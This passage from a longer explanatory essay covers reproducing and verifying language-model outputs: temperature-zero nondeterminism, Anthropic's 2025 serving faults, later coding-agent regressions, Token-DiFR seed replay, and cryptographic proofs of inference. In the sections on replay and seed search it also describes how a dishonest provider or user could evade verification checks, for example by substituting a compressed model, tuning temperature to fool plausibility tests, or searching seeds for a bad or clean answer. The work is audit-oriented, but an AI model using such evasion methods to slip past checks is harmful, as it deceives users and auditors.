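| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The phrase "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract understates the largest difference between setups. The 9% is a standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve scores, which is possible only if the highest and lowest scores are at least 17.5 points apart. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the model must have solved at least six more problems in its best setup than in its worst, with the same prompt and temperature.

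The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One early difference can change the rest of the working. On these problems, their output length typically varied by about 9,000 tokens between setups in bfloat16, compared with about 200 or fewer for the other two models.

Outputs can differ in wording and still get the same verdict. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the first DeepSeek model's outputs differed between setups on more than 90% of the problems in bfloat16, but its score had a standard deviation of only about one point. Most of the differences must have left the verdict unchanged, as with the two versions of Feynman's birthplace. In float32, the outputs differed on only 2.2% of the problems.

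Float32 takes about twice as much memory and time as bfloat16, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16-bit numbers but calculates in 32-bit ones. LayerCast uses about a third less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged.

They also argue that rounding makes scores less stable when a model samples at ordinary temperatures, but the evidence for this is weaker. With 64 sampled runs per setup on AIME, the first DeepSeek model's average score varied more in float32 than in bfloat16. Random sampling probably accounts for much of the variation they measured there.

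Yuan and colleagues repeat the popular explanation about parallel timing, and Thinking Machines quotes their version and rejects it. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues don't depend on that explanation, because they deliberately changed the hardware and batch sizes.

In one example, two outputs separated where the model had to choose between "know" and "have". In one run, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it chose "know". In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have". The gap between the two words' scores (logits) was one-eighth in the first run and almost zero in the second. One-eighth is the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step could have changed which word the model chose.

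### What the main providers offer in late 2026

Users of the leading commercial models often can't run a check at temperature zero. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't support custom temperatures, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). It also doesn't report token probabilities, so an outsider can't see whether two tokens were almost equally likely. Setting the temperature in a request to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 can cause an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Some older models, apparently including Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept the setting.

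A tester who gets an error knows that the check didn't happen, but other services accept the request and ignore the temperature setting. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page warns programmers of this, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. A tester could run a prompt "at zero" 20 times, get 20 different answers, and not realise that the model had been sampling normally.

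Software between the tester and the model can accidentally have the same effect. Agno, which makes tools for building AI agents, found that its code had treated a temperature of zero as if the user had left the setting blank. Claude then ran at its default temperature, near 1, according to Agno's *honor temperature 0 on claude for deterministic output*.

OpenAI is also moving away from seeds. It introduced its seed setting in November 2023, along with a "system fingerprint", a code identifying the server's configuration. If the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all matched, outputs were supposed to be mostly identical. OpenAI's current reference page for programmers, *Create chat completion*, marks both features as deprecated, which means the company discourages their use and may remove them. A user complained in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI's newer interface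 for programmers has no seed setting. Google still describes one in *Content generation parameters*, but promises only a "best effort" and warns that a small amount of variation is possible even at temperature zero.

The seed never worked very well. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), GPT-3.5 wrote a short news item about a journey to Mars. Five runs with the same seed and fingerprint and a temperature of zero produced four different texts. Only one of the five runs included the claim that the rover had travelled over 293 million miles. If that figure had been the error in dispute, the other four runs would not have reproduced it.

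OpenAI presented the demonstration as a success because the five texts were much more alike than five earlier ones written without a seed. But the earlier runs used a temperature of 0.7, and the seeded runs used zero. At temperature zero the model makes no random draws for a seed to control, so the lower temperature probably explains most of the improvement.

Batch-invariant software would make both settings far more useful, but the large providers don't seem to have adopted it for their public services. None of the promises above goes beyond "best effort", and the software's slower speed gives companies an obvious reason not to use it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also argues against deterministic output in principle, though it accepts that custom software can produce identical outputs, with drawbacks. For now, people who run an open model on their own machines are best able to repeat a run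 exactly, because they can install the code that Thinking Machines released.

A model's name may not identify the model a checker is running. Google (2026) announced on 8 October that it would automatically send requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI says that its label "chat-latest", which refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, switched to a different model three times between August and November 2026. If a re-run under an old name doesn't reproduce a failure, the result may not be evidence about the old model.

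### What a re-run at temperature zero can show

Suppose someone publishes one of the 1,000 Feynman outputs, chosen at random, and a sceptic runs the prompt once under similar conditions. If $s_i$ is the share of runs that produce text $i$, the chance that the two texts match is

$$\sum_i s_i^2 \le \max_i s_i = 7.8\%$$

The sceptic would therefore fail to reproduce a genuine output at least 92% of the time, so a failed re-run at temperature zero is almost no evidence that someone faked the original.

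The sceptic would do better to look for the disputed statement than for the whole text. A re-run would produce "Queens, New York" 99 times in 100. If the disputed statement were "New York City", a single re-run would miss it 99 times in 100, and there would be a 45% chance that 100 independent re-runs all missed it.

Runs at temperature zero may not be independent. If a tester sends 100 requests one after another to an otherwise idle server, the batch size is the same each time, so all 100 outputs could be identical and the tester would learn no more than from one run. On a commercial service, spreading the runs over busy and quiet hours should help vary the batch size.

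For the same reason, getting the same bad text repeatedly at temperature zero doesn't show that the failure is common. Suppose an answer can begin in five ways. One has a probability of 24% and leads to a dangerous recommendation, while the other four have 19% each and lead to safe ones. Essentially every run at temperature zero would give the dangerous recommendation, compared with about a quarter of runs at temperature 1. If the dangerous opening had 18% instead and one of the safe ones 25%, essentially every run at temperature zero would be safe, though nearly one user in five would still get the dangerous answer at temperature 1. Chat services normally sample, so a re-run at temperature zero may not match the conditions that produced the screenshot.

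The count of 8 in 1,000 is similarly misleading, because rounding can only swap tokens whose scores are nearly equal. If the scores behind "Queens" and "New York City" were one-eighth apart, as in the example of "know" and "have", then at temperature 1 the model would choose "New York City" about 47% of the time it chose either. Even with a gap of one-half, the figure would be 38%.

This also makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a bad answer at temperature zero as a rounding error. Rounding would be very unlikely to promote a token that scored 5 points below its rival, like the bad token in the two-token example at the start. If rounding did cause a harmful answer, the harmful token's score must already have been close to the top score, so users at ordinary temperatures would probably get that token often.

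## Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Rounding makes outputs vary even on machines that are working properly, but in August 2025 some of the machines running Anthropic's Claude models were not working properly. By the end of the month, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers, and some suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude or quietly changing the models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Almost any one of these examples could have been a fluke, but on 17 September Anthropic published a postmortem (an engineering report on what went wrong) in which it blamed three separate faults in the systems that run the models for customers.

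### Three faults at once

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| Servers corrupted the output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Software could drop the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, and some use of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | About 26 August to 5 September |

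The dates come from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, and from InfoQ's summary of the postmortem, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The two sources don't fully agree. InfoQ reports that the dropped-token fault lasted almost two weeks and mentions only Haiku 3.5.

The routing fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the maximum length of text a model can take in at once. At first the fault affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests. The share grew from 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

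A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused the corruption. It led to an error while the model was generating tokens, and Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic had noticed a problem with Opus 4.1 within days. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a notice from late August that attributed the problem to an update to the software that runs the models, and said Anthropic had reversed the update for Opus 4.1. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) says that episode lasted 56.5 hours. If the same fault caused that episode, as the dates suggest, Sonnet 4 users kept getting corrupted answers for about five days after Opus 4.1 had recovered.

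The third problem was in the step that discards unlikely tokens before the random draw. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the highest-scoring tokens. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could make that method omit the highest-scoring token.

In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, the most likely token is the one for looking up the order. If the fault removed it at temperature 1, the chance of a refusal would rise from 1.9% to 5.3%, and the chance of passing the case to a human would rise from 20% to 56%. At temperature zero, the system would pass the case to a human every time the fault occurred. Unlike rounding, this fault could remove a token with a probability of 99%. If that token was the first word of a refusal, the model would have to begin its answer some other way.

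### Why re-runs came out clean

Someone checking a reported failure could have copied the prompt, model name, settings and entire conversation without reproducing the original conditions, because the request might have gone to a different server. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Two of the faults occurred only on TPUs, so re-runs on the other chips would not have reproduced them. Neither the user nor a reader of the transcript can tell which chip handled a request.

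Suppose a certain bad answer appears in 10% of runs on the wrongly configured servers and in 0.1% of runs elsewhere. In the hour when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the overall failure probability would have been

$$0.16 \times 0.10 + 0.84 \times 0.001 \approx 1.7\%$$

and about 95% of the failures would have come from the wrong servers. Someone who ran the prompt 100 times during that hour would have had an 82% chance of seeing the bad answer at least once. On a day when only 1% of requests went astray, the chance would have been 18%. After the repair it would have been about 10%. A hundred clean runs on 5 September would therefore have been entirely honest and would have shown almost nothing about what happened on 31 August.

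Those figures apply only if each request goes to a server at random. If a service tends to send one person's requests to the same servers, re-runs from a single account aren't independent. One user would then see the failure repeatedly while another never saw it, and each could sincerely believe the other was making things up. Re-runs from several accounts would help, but only while the fault lasted.

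The faults also overlapped. According to the postmortem, each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports "didn't point to any single cause". A repair that worked could look like a failure if users were still complaining about another fault. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had resolved two faults but was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

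### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic explained in its postmortem, which Willison quotes, that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Evaluations normally grade the finished answer. If Claude wrote one wrong token in a program, then noticed and corrected it, the program would still pass, even though the user might have seen the mistake.

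A fault that affects a small share of requests is also hard to detect in an average score. Suppose 1% of requests go to bad servers, where accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. The overall score falls only to 79.8%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so the drop would be too small to detect. Yet a service with a million requests a day would be giving 2,000 extra wrong answers daily.

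Mike Hearn thought Anthropic had relied too much on evaluations of this sort. In a Hacker News comment reported by InfoQ, he pointed out that there seemed to be no unit tests, which are small programs that automatically check one piece of code. Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. The criticism seems fair for the dropped token. A unit test could compare the approximate method's list with the correct one and fail if the top token was missing, however well the model recovered, but it would have to run on the affected chips with the settings used for customers. The criticism applies less well to the routing fault, because every server might pass its own tests while receiving the wrong requests.

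Anthropic's privacy rules made the investigation harder because they limit how and when its engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore often couldn't examine the conversations they needed to reproduce a bug. A developer can normally repeat a run under the original conditions, but here Anthropic didn't know which conditions mattered. Its failure to reproduce a reported fault was therefore weaker evidence against the report than users might have assumed.

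Anthropic said that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders have no independent confirmation of this, but the company's detailed account of three bugs seems to explain the decline without a secret policy of throttling. A bad output is often better evidence that something has gone wrong than of the cause. If Anthropic's denial is true, users who suspected throttling had correctly noticed that Claude had got worse but were mistaken about the reason.

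### Telling a fault from bad luck

Most complaints that a model has "got dumber" would look the same if nothing had changed. Suppose a million people each use a coding model ten times in a week, and each session has a 10% chance of going badly. About 1,600 of them will have at least five bad sessions by chance. Some of those people, who may have used the model happily for months, will post about it.

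OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that engineers had spent a week working through possible causes and found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. They found several smaller ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. Accuracy also fell when Codex summarised a long conversation several times to make room for more text, which was happening in a growing share of sessions.

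They also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. For example, an English answer about a piece of code ended in Korean. OpenAI said the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

A strange symptom like that is much easier to recognise as a fault than a general decline is. Suppose a healthy model switches languages in one session in a million, and a fault makes it do so in one in 400. A million sessions would then contain about 2,500 such answers instead of one. If a different fault added 2,500 sessions of mediocre code to the 100,000 that would have gone badly anyway, hardly anyone would be able to tell. Thai characters in an English answer were therefore good evidence of a fault, even in a screenshot, if the screenshot was real.

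Engineers need more information to trace other symptoms. OpenAI improved the command for sending feedback from Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it and check whether the bad reports clustered on particular machines. Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped it to identify and isolate its bugs. In both cases, details that let engineers connect a complaint to a possible cause helped more than the number of people complaining.

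The Codex investigation shows that a developer can search seriously for faults and still miss a real one. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a programmer who publishes as johnzfitch describes tracing a fault in how Codex ran other programs to a security change that OpenAI had released on 1 October, 30 days before it published the investigation's findings. johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with measurements and steps for reproducing the fault, and OpenAI accepted a repair the next day. The fault doesn't account for every complaint, because reports of a decline had begun around the launch of a new model on 15 September, before the fault existed.

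### Claude Code and GLM-5 in 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn until 10 April.
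- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. It removed the instruction four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a drop of 3% on one evaluation.

The bug in clearing old reasoning made outputs especially hard to check. The visible conversation could be complete and unaltered, but the model no longer received the reasoning behind its earlier actions, so it became forgetful and repetitive. A sceptic who copied the conversation into a new session would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the bug appeared only after an hour's pause.

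At first, two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's own staff, and finding the cause took over a week. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. As in 2025, the company had trouble telling the early reports from normal variation, and it credited users who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples". It has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.

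Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is harder to reconcile with the change of 4 March, a deliberate change that Anthropic had associated with slightly lower intelligence in its own tests. Anthropic did tell users about it in the product, and they could choose a higher setting. But users who said that Claude Code had become less capable because the company wanted faster answers were roughly correct on this point.

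Heavy traffic caused a different failure at Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users of its GLM-5 models reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters, which the company could not reproduce under ordinary conditions. After weeks of work, its engineers simulated the live service's load and got 3 to 5 bad outputs per 10,000 requests. One cause lay in the memory that stores the model's intermediate results for earlier text. The system could reassign part of that memory to a new request while it was still writing the previous request's data there.

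The article also says that a repair cut the rate of bad outputs from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. Those figures don't fit the simulation, whose rate was 0.03% to 0.05%. The engineers may have simulated an unusually heavy load, or one set of numbers may be wrong. Even at 0.001%, a service with hundreds of millions of requests a day would produce thousands of bad outputs.

Zhipu's solution included a way to catch failures as they happen. To speed up generation, GLM-5 uses a common method in which software guesses several tokens ahead and the model accepts the guesses that match its own predictions. The model accepted unusually few guesses when it produced garbled text and unusually many when it repeated itself. Zhipu now stops an output if the number of accepted guesses leaves the normal range, so it doesn't have to recreate the conditions that caused the failure.

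### The model or the service

Anthropic called its 2025 problems infrastructure bugs, which takes some of the blame off the models. When the software dropped the most likely token, Claude had already given that token the highest score. The resulting mistake isn't evidence that Haiku 3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, and replaying a recorded output on a copy of the model without the bug might have revealed the missing token. A critic who claimed that Haiku 3.5 couldn't write a simple program would need to show it failing on a server that was working correctly.

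The same output does refute a claim that Anthropic's customers never receive corrupted answers. Customers buy answers from a service, and it makes little difference to someone who acted on a bad answer whether the fault lay in training or in a compiler. The Claude Code case shows the difference between the two claims, because the changes didn't affect Anthropic's API. In early April, a researcher testing Opus 4.6 through the API could correctly have reported no decline, while a Claude Code user could correctly have reported one.

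A developer can therefore answer some accusations by blaming its servers, but it should have to support that answer with evidence. An infrastructure bug is as easy to claim as a fluke, and as hard for an outsider to check. Anthropic's explanation was credible largely because the company named the models, dates and causes, and admitted that one request in six was misrouted in the worst hour.

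## Replaying an output with a shared seed

Customers had to rely on Anthropic's account of what went wrong on its servers in 2025, because they couldn't check whether an answer came from a correctly running copy of Claude. People who use open models through a hosting company have a similar problem. When testers compared companies' versions of Kimi K2 with a reference version, some were only 61% to 72% similar to it in how they used tools.

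Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite both cases as reasons for Token-DiFR, a method for checking that a provider ran the model it claims to have run. The provider and the verifier must both know the seed. The verifier, who has a trusted copy of the model, replays the recorded output and checks at every step whether the model would have chosen the recorded token with that seed. The verifier does not generate a new answer for comparison.

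### How the seed picks a token

Instead of drawing one random number at each step, vLLM, a popular program for running open models, draws a separate one for every token on the list, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's score. The token with the highest total wins:

$$z_i = l_i + T g_i$$

Here $l_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is random noise. The noise is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability it would have in ordinary sampling. The seed fixes all the noise, so the same scores and seed always give the same token. At temperature zero the noise disappears and the token with the highest score is chosen.

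If $w$ is the verifier's winner and $r$ is the recorded token, the gap between them is

$$\delta = (l_w + T g_w) - (l_r + T g_r)$$

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the correct answer is "No". At temperature 1, the verifier calculates these totals for the first token:

| Token | Score | Probability | Noise | Total | Gap if this is the recorded token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
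| "No" | 3.0 | 72% | 0.41 | 3.41 | 0.04 |
| "Yes" | 2.0 | 27% | 1.45 | 3.45 | 0 |
| "Perhaps" | −1.0 | 1% | 0.30 | −0.70 | 4.15 |

With this seed, sampling picks the dangerous answer, "Yes", even though "No" is much more likely. If the recorded token is "Yes", the gap is zero and the token passes. If it is "No", the gap is only 0.04, and rounding could explain it, because the provider's machine may have calculated slightly different scores. A recorded "Perhaps" would be very hard to explain by rounding.

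A different seed might have given the three tokens noise of 1.10, −0.35 and 0.62. "No" would then have had the highest total, 4.10, and a recorded "Yes" would have had a gap of 2.45. The probability of "Yes" is 27% with either seed, so the seed is needed to tell whether the model would have produced it on this run.

The verifier repeats this for every token and averages the gaps, after capping very large ones so a few odd tokens don't dominate. The average has to fall below a threshold based on runs the verifier trusts.

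At each step the verifier continues from the recorded text, even where it would have chosen a different token. A rounding difference therefore usually causes a mismatch at only one token, whereas in the 1,000 runs about Richard Feynman it could change the rest of the answer. Because the whole text is available from the start, the model can also process all the positions at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer.

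### How well the method detects changes

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B). Each model answered 2,000 prompts at temperature 1. Some runs were correctly configured but used different GPUs or software, and others had a deliberate fault.

The paper's headline figure is that over 98% of tokens match. For the two smaller models, about 99% of tokens matched in honest runs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the match rate ranged from almost 100% on the verifier's own type of GPU to 97% on an older type and 95% with different software.

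Those percentages are less decisive than they seem, because 76% to 85% of tokens matched even with the wrong seed. Many tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, are nearly certain whatever the noise. A 300-token answer from Llama would still have only about 3 mismatches with the right seed, compared with about 70 with the wrong one.

The next table is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. It gives the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty run looks worse than an honest batch. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

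| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Model compressed to 4 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.769 |

Compressing a model means storing its weights with fewer digits, which saves the provider money but makes the answers slightly worse. Token-DiFR detects compression almost perfectly with 300 tokens. If the verifier accepts false alarms from only 1% of honest batches, the score drops to 0.977, which is still good.

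The small temperature change is much harder to detect. By the stricter measure, detection was no better than chance even with 10,000 tokens. A slightly higher temperature multiplies all the noise by the same amount, which rarely changes which token is chosen. Text generated at temperature 1.1 matched the verifier's choices 99% of the time, more often than honest text from the older GPUs did.

The table pools honest runs from two types of GPU, so the verifier has to tolerate the differences between them. When the verifier had the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice between the two most likely tokens. On pooled hardware, they couldn't detect the bug from the average gap, but they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens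 by counting only the very largest gaps.

### Plausible text and generated text

Several other methods check only whether a text is plausible for a model. The simplest, which needs no seed, averages $-\ln p$ over the recorded tokens, where $p$ is the model's probability for each token. A higher average means a less plausible text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was about 0.5 whether the seed was right or wrong, so this method can't show whether a particular run produced the text.

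A dishonest provider can also manipulate average plausibility. Karvonen and colleagues lowered a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the proper model's. The plausibility test then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

When a failure is disputed, a plausibility check may make a real failure look suspicious because it is rare. A token with a probability of 0.7% has a $-\ln p$ of about 5, which is higher than for 99% of the tokens in Llama's honest outputs. A replay can show that the sampling noise did favour that token.

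Other methods record a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations while it runs. Karvonen and colleagues also propose one of these, and it can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. But a provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it and record a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say such a fingerprint proves "reconstructability" and not "generation authenticity".

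*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test for people who have only a chat window or an API. The user sends a service many short questions and compares the distribution of its one-token answers with the distribution from a trusted copy of the model. This can expose a provider that has substituted another model, but it does not show whether the model produced a particular text.

### Replaying a disputed failure

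Replay could help to settle a dispute over a screenshot, though this is an inference from the results of Karvonen and colleagues, who wrote about auditing providers and don't discuss disputed screenshots. Suppose somebody has kept the full prompt (including any hidden context), the exact model version, the settings and the seed. If the model generated the text, a replay should match it almost everywhere, however unlikely the text was. If a person typed it, the replay should show large gaps throughout.

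The wrong-seed results give a rough idea of how much text this would take. A hundred tokens, or about 75 words, were enough for an almost perfect score, but ten were not, so a one-line insult would be hard to check by itself. The test was probably harder than detecting a typical forgery, because the same model wrote the wrong-seed texts in answer to the same prompts. However, the researchers drew their tokens at random from many answers, and a single answer may be less informative if most of its tokens are predictable.

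A forger who asked the model to write an abusive message, then presented it as the reply to a homework question, would probably fail as well. With the homework question as the prompt, most of the abusive tokens would have very low scores, and the noise would seldom raise them enough to be selected.

A forger would do better to change one word of a genuine answer. In honest runs of Llama, the verifier's settings would have discarded about 4 in 10,000 of the generated tokens before the draw, which makes the gap infinite for those tokens. At that rate, about 8% of genuine 200-token answers would contain at least one such token, so finding one is a reason to look more closely but not proof of an edit. A single mismatch would be enough to prove an edit if the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and batch-invariant software, which removes the rounding differences.

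A failed replay also doesn't show who is at fault. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using temperature zero so that they didn't need a seed. Groq's outputs were close to those of the uncompressed model. Outputs from Cerebras and DeepInfra were less close, but both companies were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A user who replayed a genuine output without the right system prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that it was fake.

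A serving fault would also make a replay fail. When a bug on Anthropic's servers dropped the most likely token, the answers were genuine, but they would have failed a replay on a copy of the model without the bug. The verifier could check for a fault by replaying other people's outputs from the same servers on the same day, because a fault should affect many records, whereas a forgery would affect only one.

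### Models that outsiders can't run

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, which the companies behind the most popular chatbots keep secret. In a dispute about Claude or ChatGPT, only the developer could replay the output, and outsiders would have to trust its report of the result.

A zero-knowledge proof could remove some of that need for trust. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about them but prevents the provider from swapping them later without detection. The provider then proves mathematically that a calculation with those weights had a certain result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

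Karvonen and colleagues dismissed this approach as too slow. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to make the commitment for a model with 13 billion weights and 803 seconds for a proof. Multiplying both times by 2,000 tokens gives about 23 days and 18 days. These estimates seem to have been far too pessimistic even then. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the 803 seconds with its own run of zkLLM on an input of 2,048 tokens, which suggests that one proof could cover a long text. The commitment also doesn't need to be repeated for every token, since the weights stay the same.

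Proofs have also become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives published proving times of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one GPU, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). It still needs roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so a provider would be more likely to use it for selected answers than for all of them.

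FlashProve doesn't yet prove enough to settle a dispute over a reported failure. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that by default it proves a single token, the one temperature zero would have chosen, and doesn't check sampling. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. A reply that someone has cut short also passes as a shorter reply, so the proof wouldn't show whether a reply had been cropped.

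Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token, where the model stopped, and the random choices that followed from the seed. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, a proof covering 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, in which rounding never depends on the hardware or the batch, so each combination of prompt, seed and weights has exactly one correct output. A provider accused over a forged answer could expose the forgery by proving what the model produced from that prompt and seed.

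This only works if the provider was already running the whole-number version when the user got the answer. At temperature zero, that version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same token as the ordinary one at only 86.3% of positions, so a proof made afterwards would often be about a different text. Sable also doesn't hide the weights properly. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them, so Sable in its present form can't be used for a secret model.

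Two other proposals try to avoid changing the model's arithmetic. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to the scores it used at each choice, then proves for selected requests how far those scores were from the promised model's. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs that would cover random sampling and keep the system prompt secret, but one of the proofs took 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model.

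### Missing seeds and retired models

Even with an open model, users rarely have everything they need to replay an output. Chat services don't normally display their system prompts or seeds, and OpenAI is phasing out its seed setting. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers let users set a seed for each request and adopt a common sampling method, which takes only a few dozen lines of code.

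Sampling at temperature zero needs no seed, but the check then covers only answers generated at that temperature. A dishonest provider could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

Shortcuts that speed up generation also make replay harder. GLM-5, for example, uses a method in which software guesses several tokens ahead. Each token may then be an accepted guess, a replacement for a rejected one, or an extra token after a run of accepted guesses. The random choice works differently in each case, so the provider would have to record which kind each token was. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to check such outputs but haven't tested it.

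Replay also becomes impossible when a provider withdraws a model and keeps or deletes the only copy. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a study based on 320 outputs from two OpenAI models, warns that the provider may since have withdrawn those versions. It therefore offers its saved outputs so that anyone can repeat the analysis, even if they can't generate the outputs again.

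A cryptographic proof made at the time of the answer remains valid after the model is retired, and checking it doesn't require the weights. But someone has to ask for the proof in time, and people usually start to doubt an answer only after it has become famous.

### Searching for a bad seed

If users can choose the seed, they can keep trying seeds until one produces a failure. If a dangerous answer comes up once in 10,000 runs, trying 30,000 seeds would very probably find it. With answers of 300 tokens and a price of $3 per million tokens, the search would cost $27. The model would really have produced the answer, and a replay would reproduce it, but the record wouldn't include the other 29,999 attempts.

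A developer could play the same trick in reverse by publishing a clean answer from a carefully chosen seed.

Searching is much less useful for giving a typed text a false pedigree. If the average value of $-\ln p$ is 0.5, as it was for Llama's own outputs, a particular 200-token text has a probability of

$$e^{-0.5 \times 200} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$$

Even a 64-bit seed has only about $2 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, so almost certainly no seed would produce the text, and a typed text would normally be even less probable. But if a short reply of five tokens has a probability of one in a million, a forger with an open model could easily find a seed that produces it. The scores don't depend on the seed, so the forger would calculate them once and then generate only the noise for each seed.

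Searching would be more limited if neither side could choose the seed alone. Sable calculates the seed from a number the user supplies, so the provider can't pick a convenient one. In a dispute about a failure, however, the user may be the one with a reason to search. The seed could instead combine a number from each side, with the provider committing to its number before it sees the user's. Users could still send the same prompt thousands of times and publish only the worst answer, but they would have to do it through the provider, which could count the requests.

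A successful replay shows that the model produces the text from that prompt with that seed. Anyone with a copy of an open model could have generated the text, so the replay doesn't show who received it or when. Showing that would require a signed record of the conversation.

A replay also can't show how often the failure happens with other seeds. The verifier does learn the probability of every token in the recorded answer, and can see where the answer went wrong. In the medicine example, the replay would show that "Yes" had a 27% chance, so it was not a rare result. But longer answers can go wrong in many places and in many different words, and the replay shows only one of these possibilities. Estimating the failure probability would still take many runs with new seeds.

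## Conversation records signed by the user and the provider

Replaying an output can't show who received it, when, or what came before it in the conversation. Those facts are central to lawsuits that families have brought against chatbot companies after a suicide. Much of the evidence consists of long conversations, and each side can quote the parts that help it.

### Excerpts and full logs in *Raine* and *Garcia*

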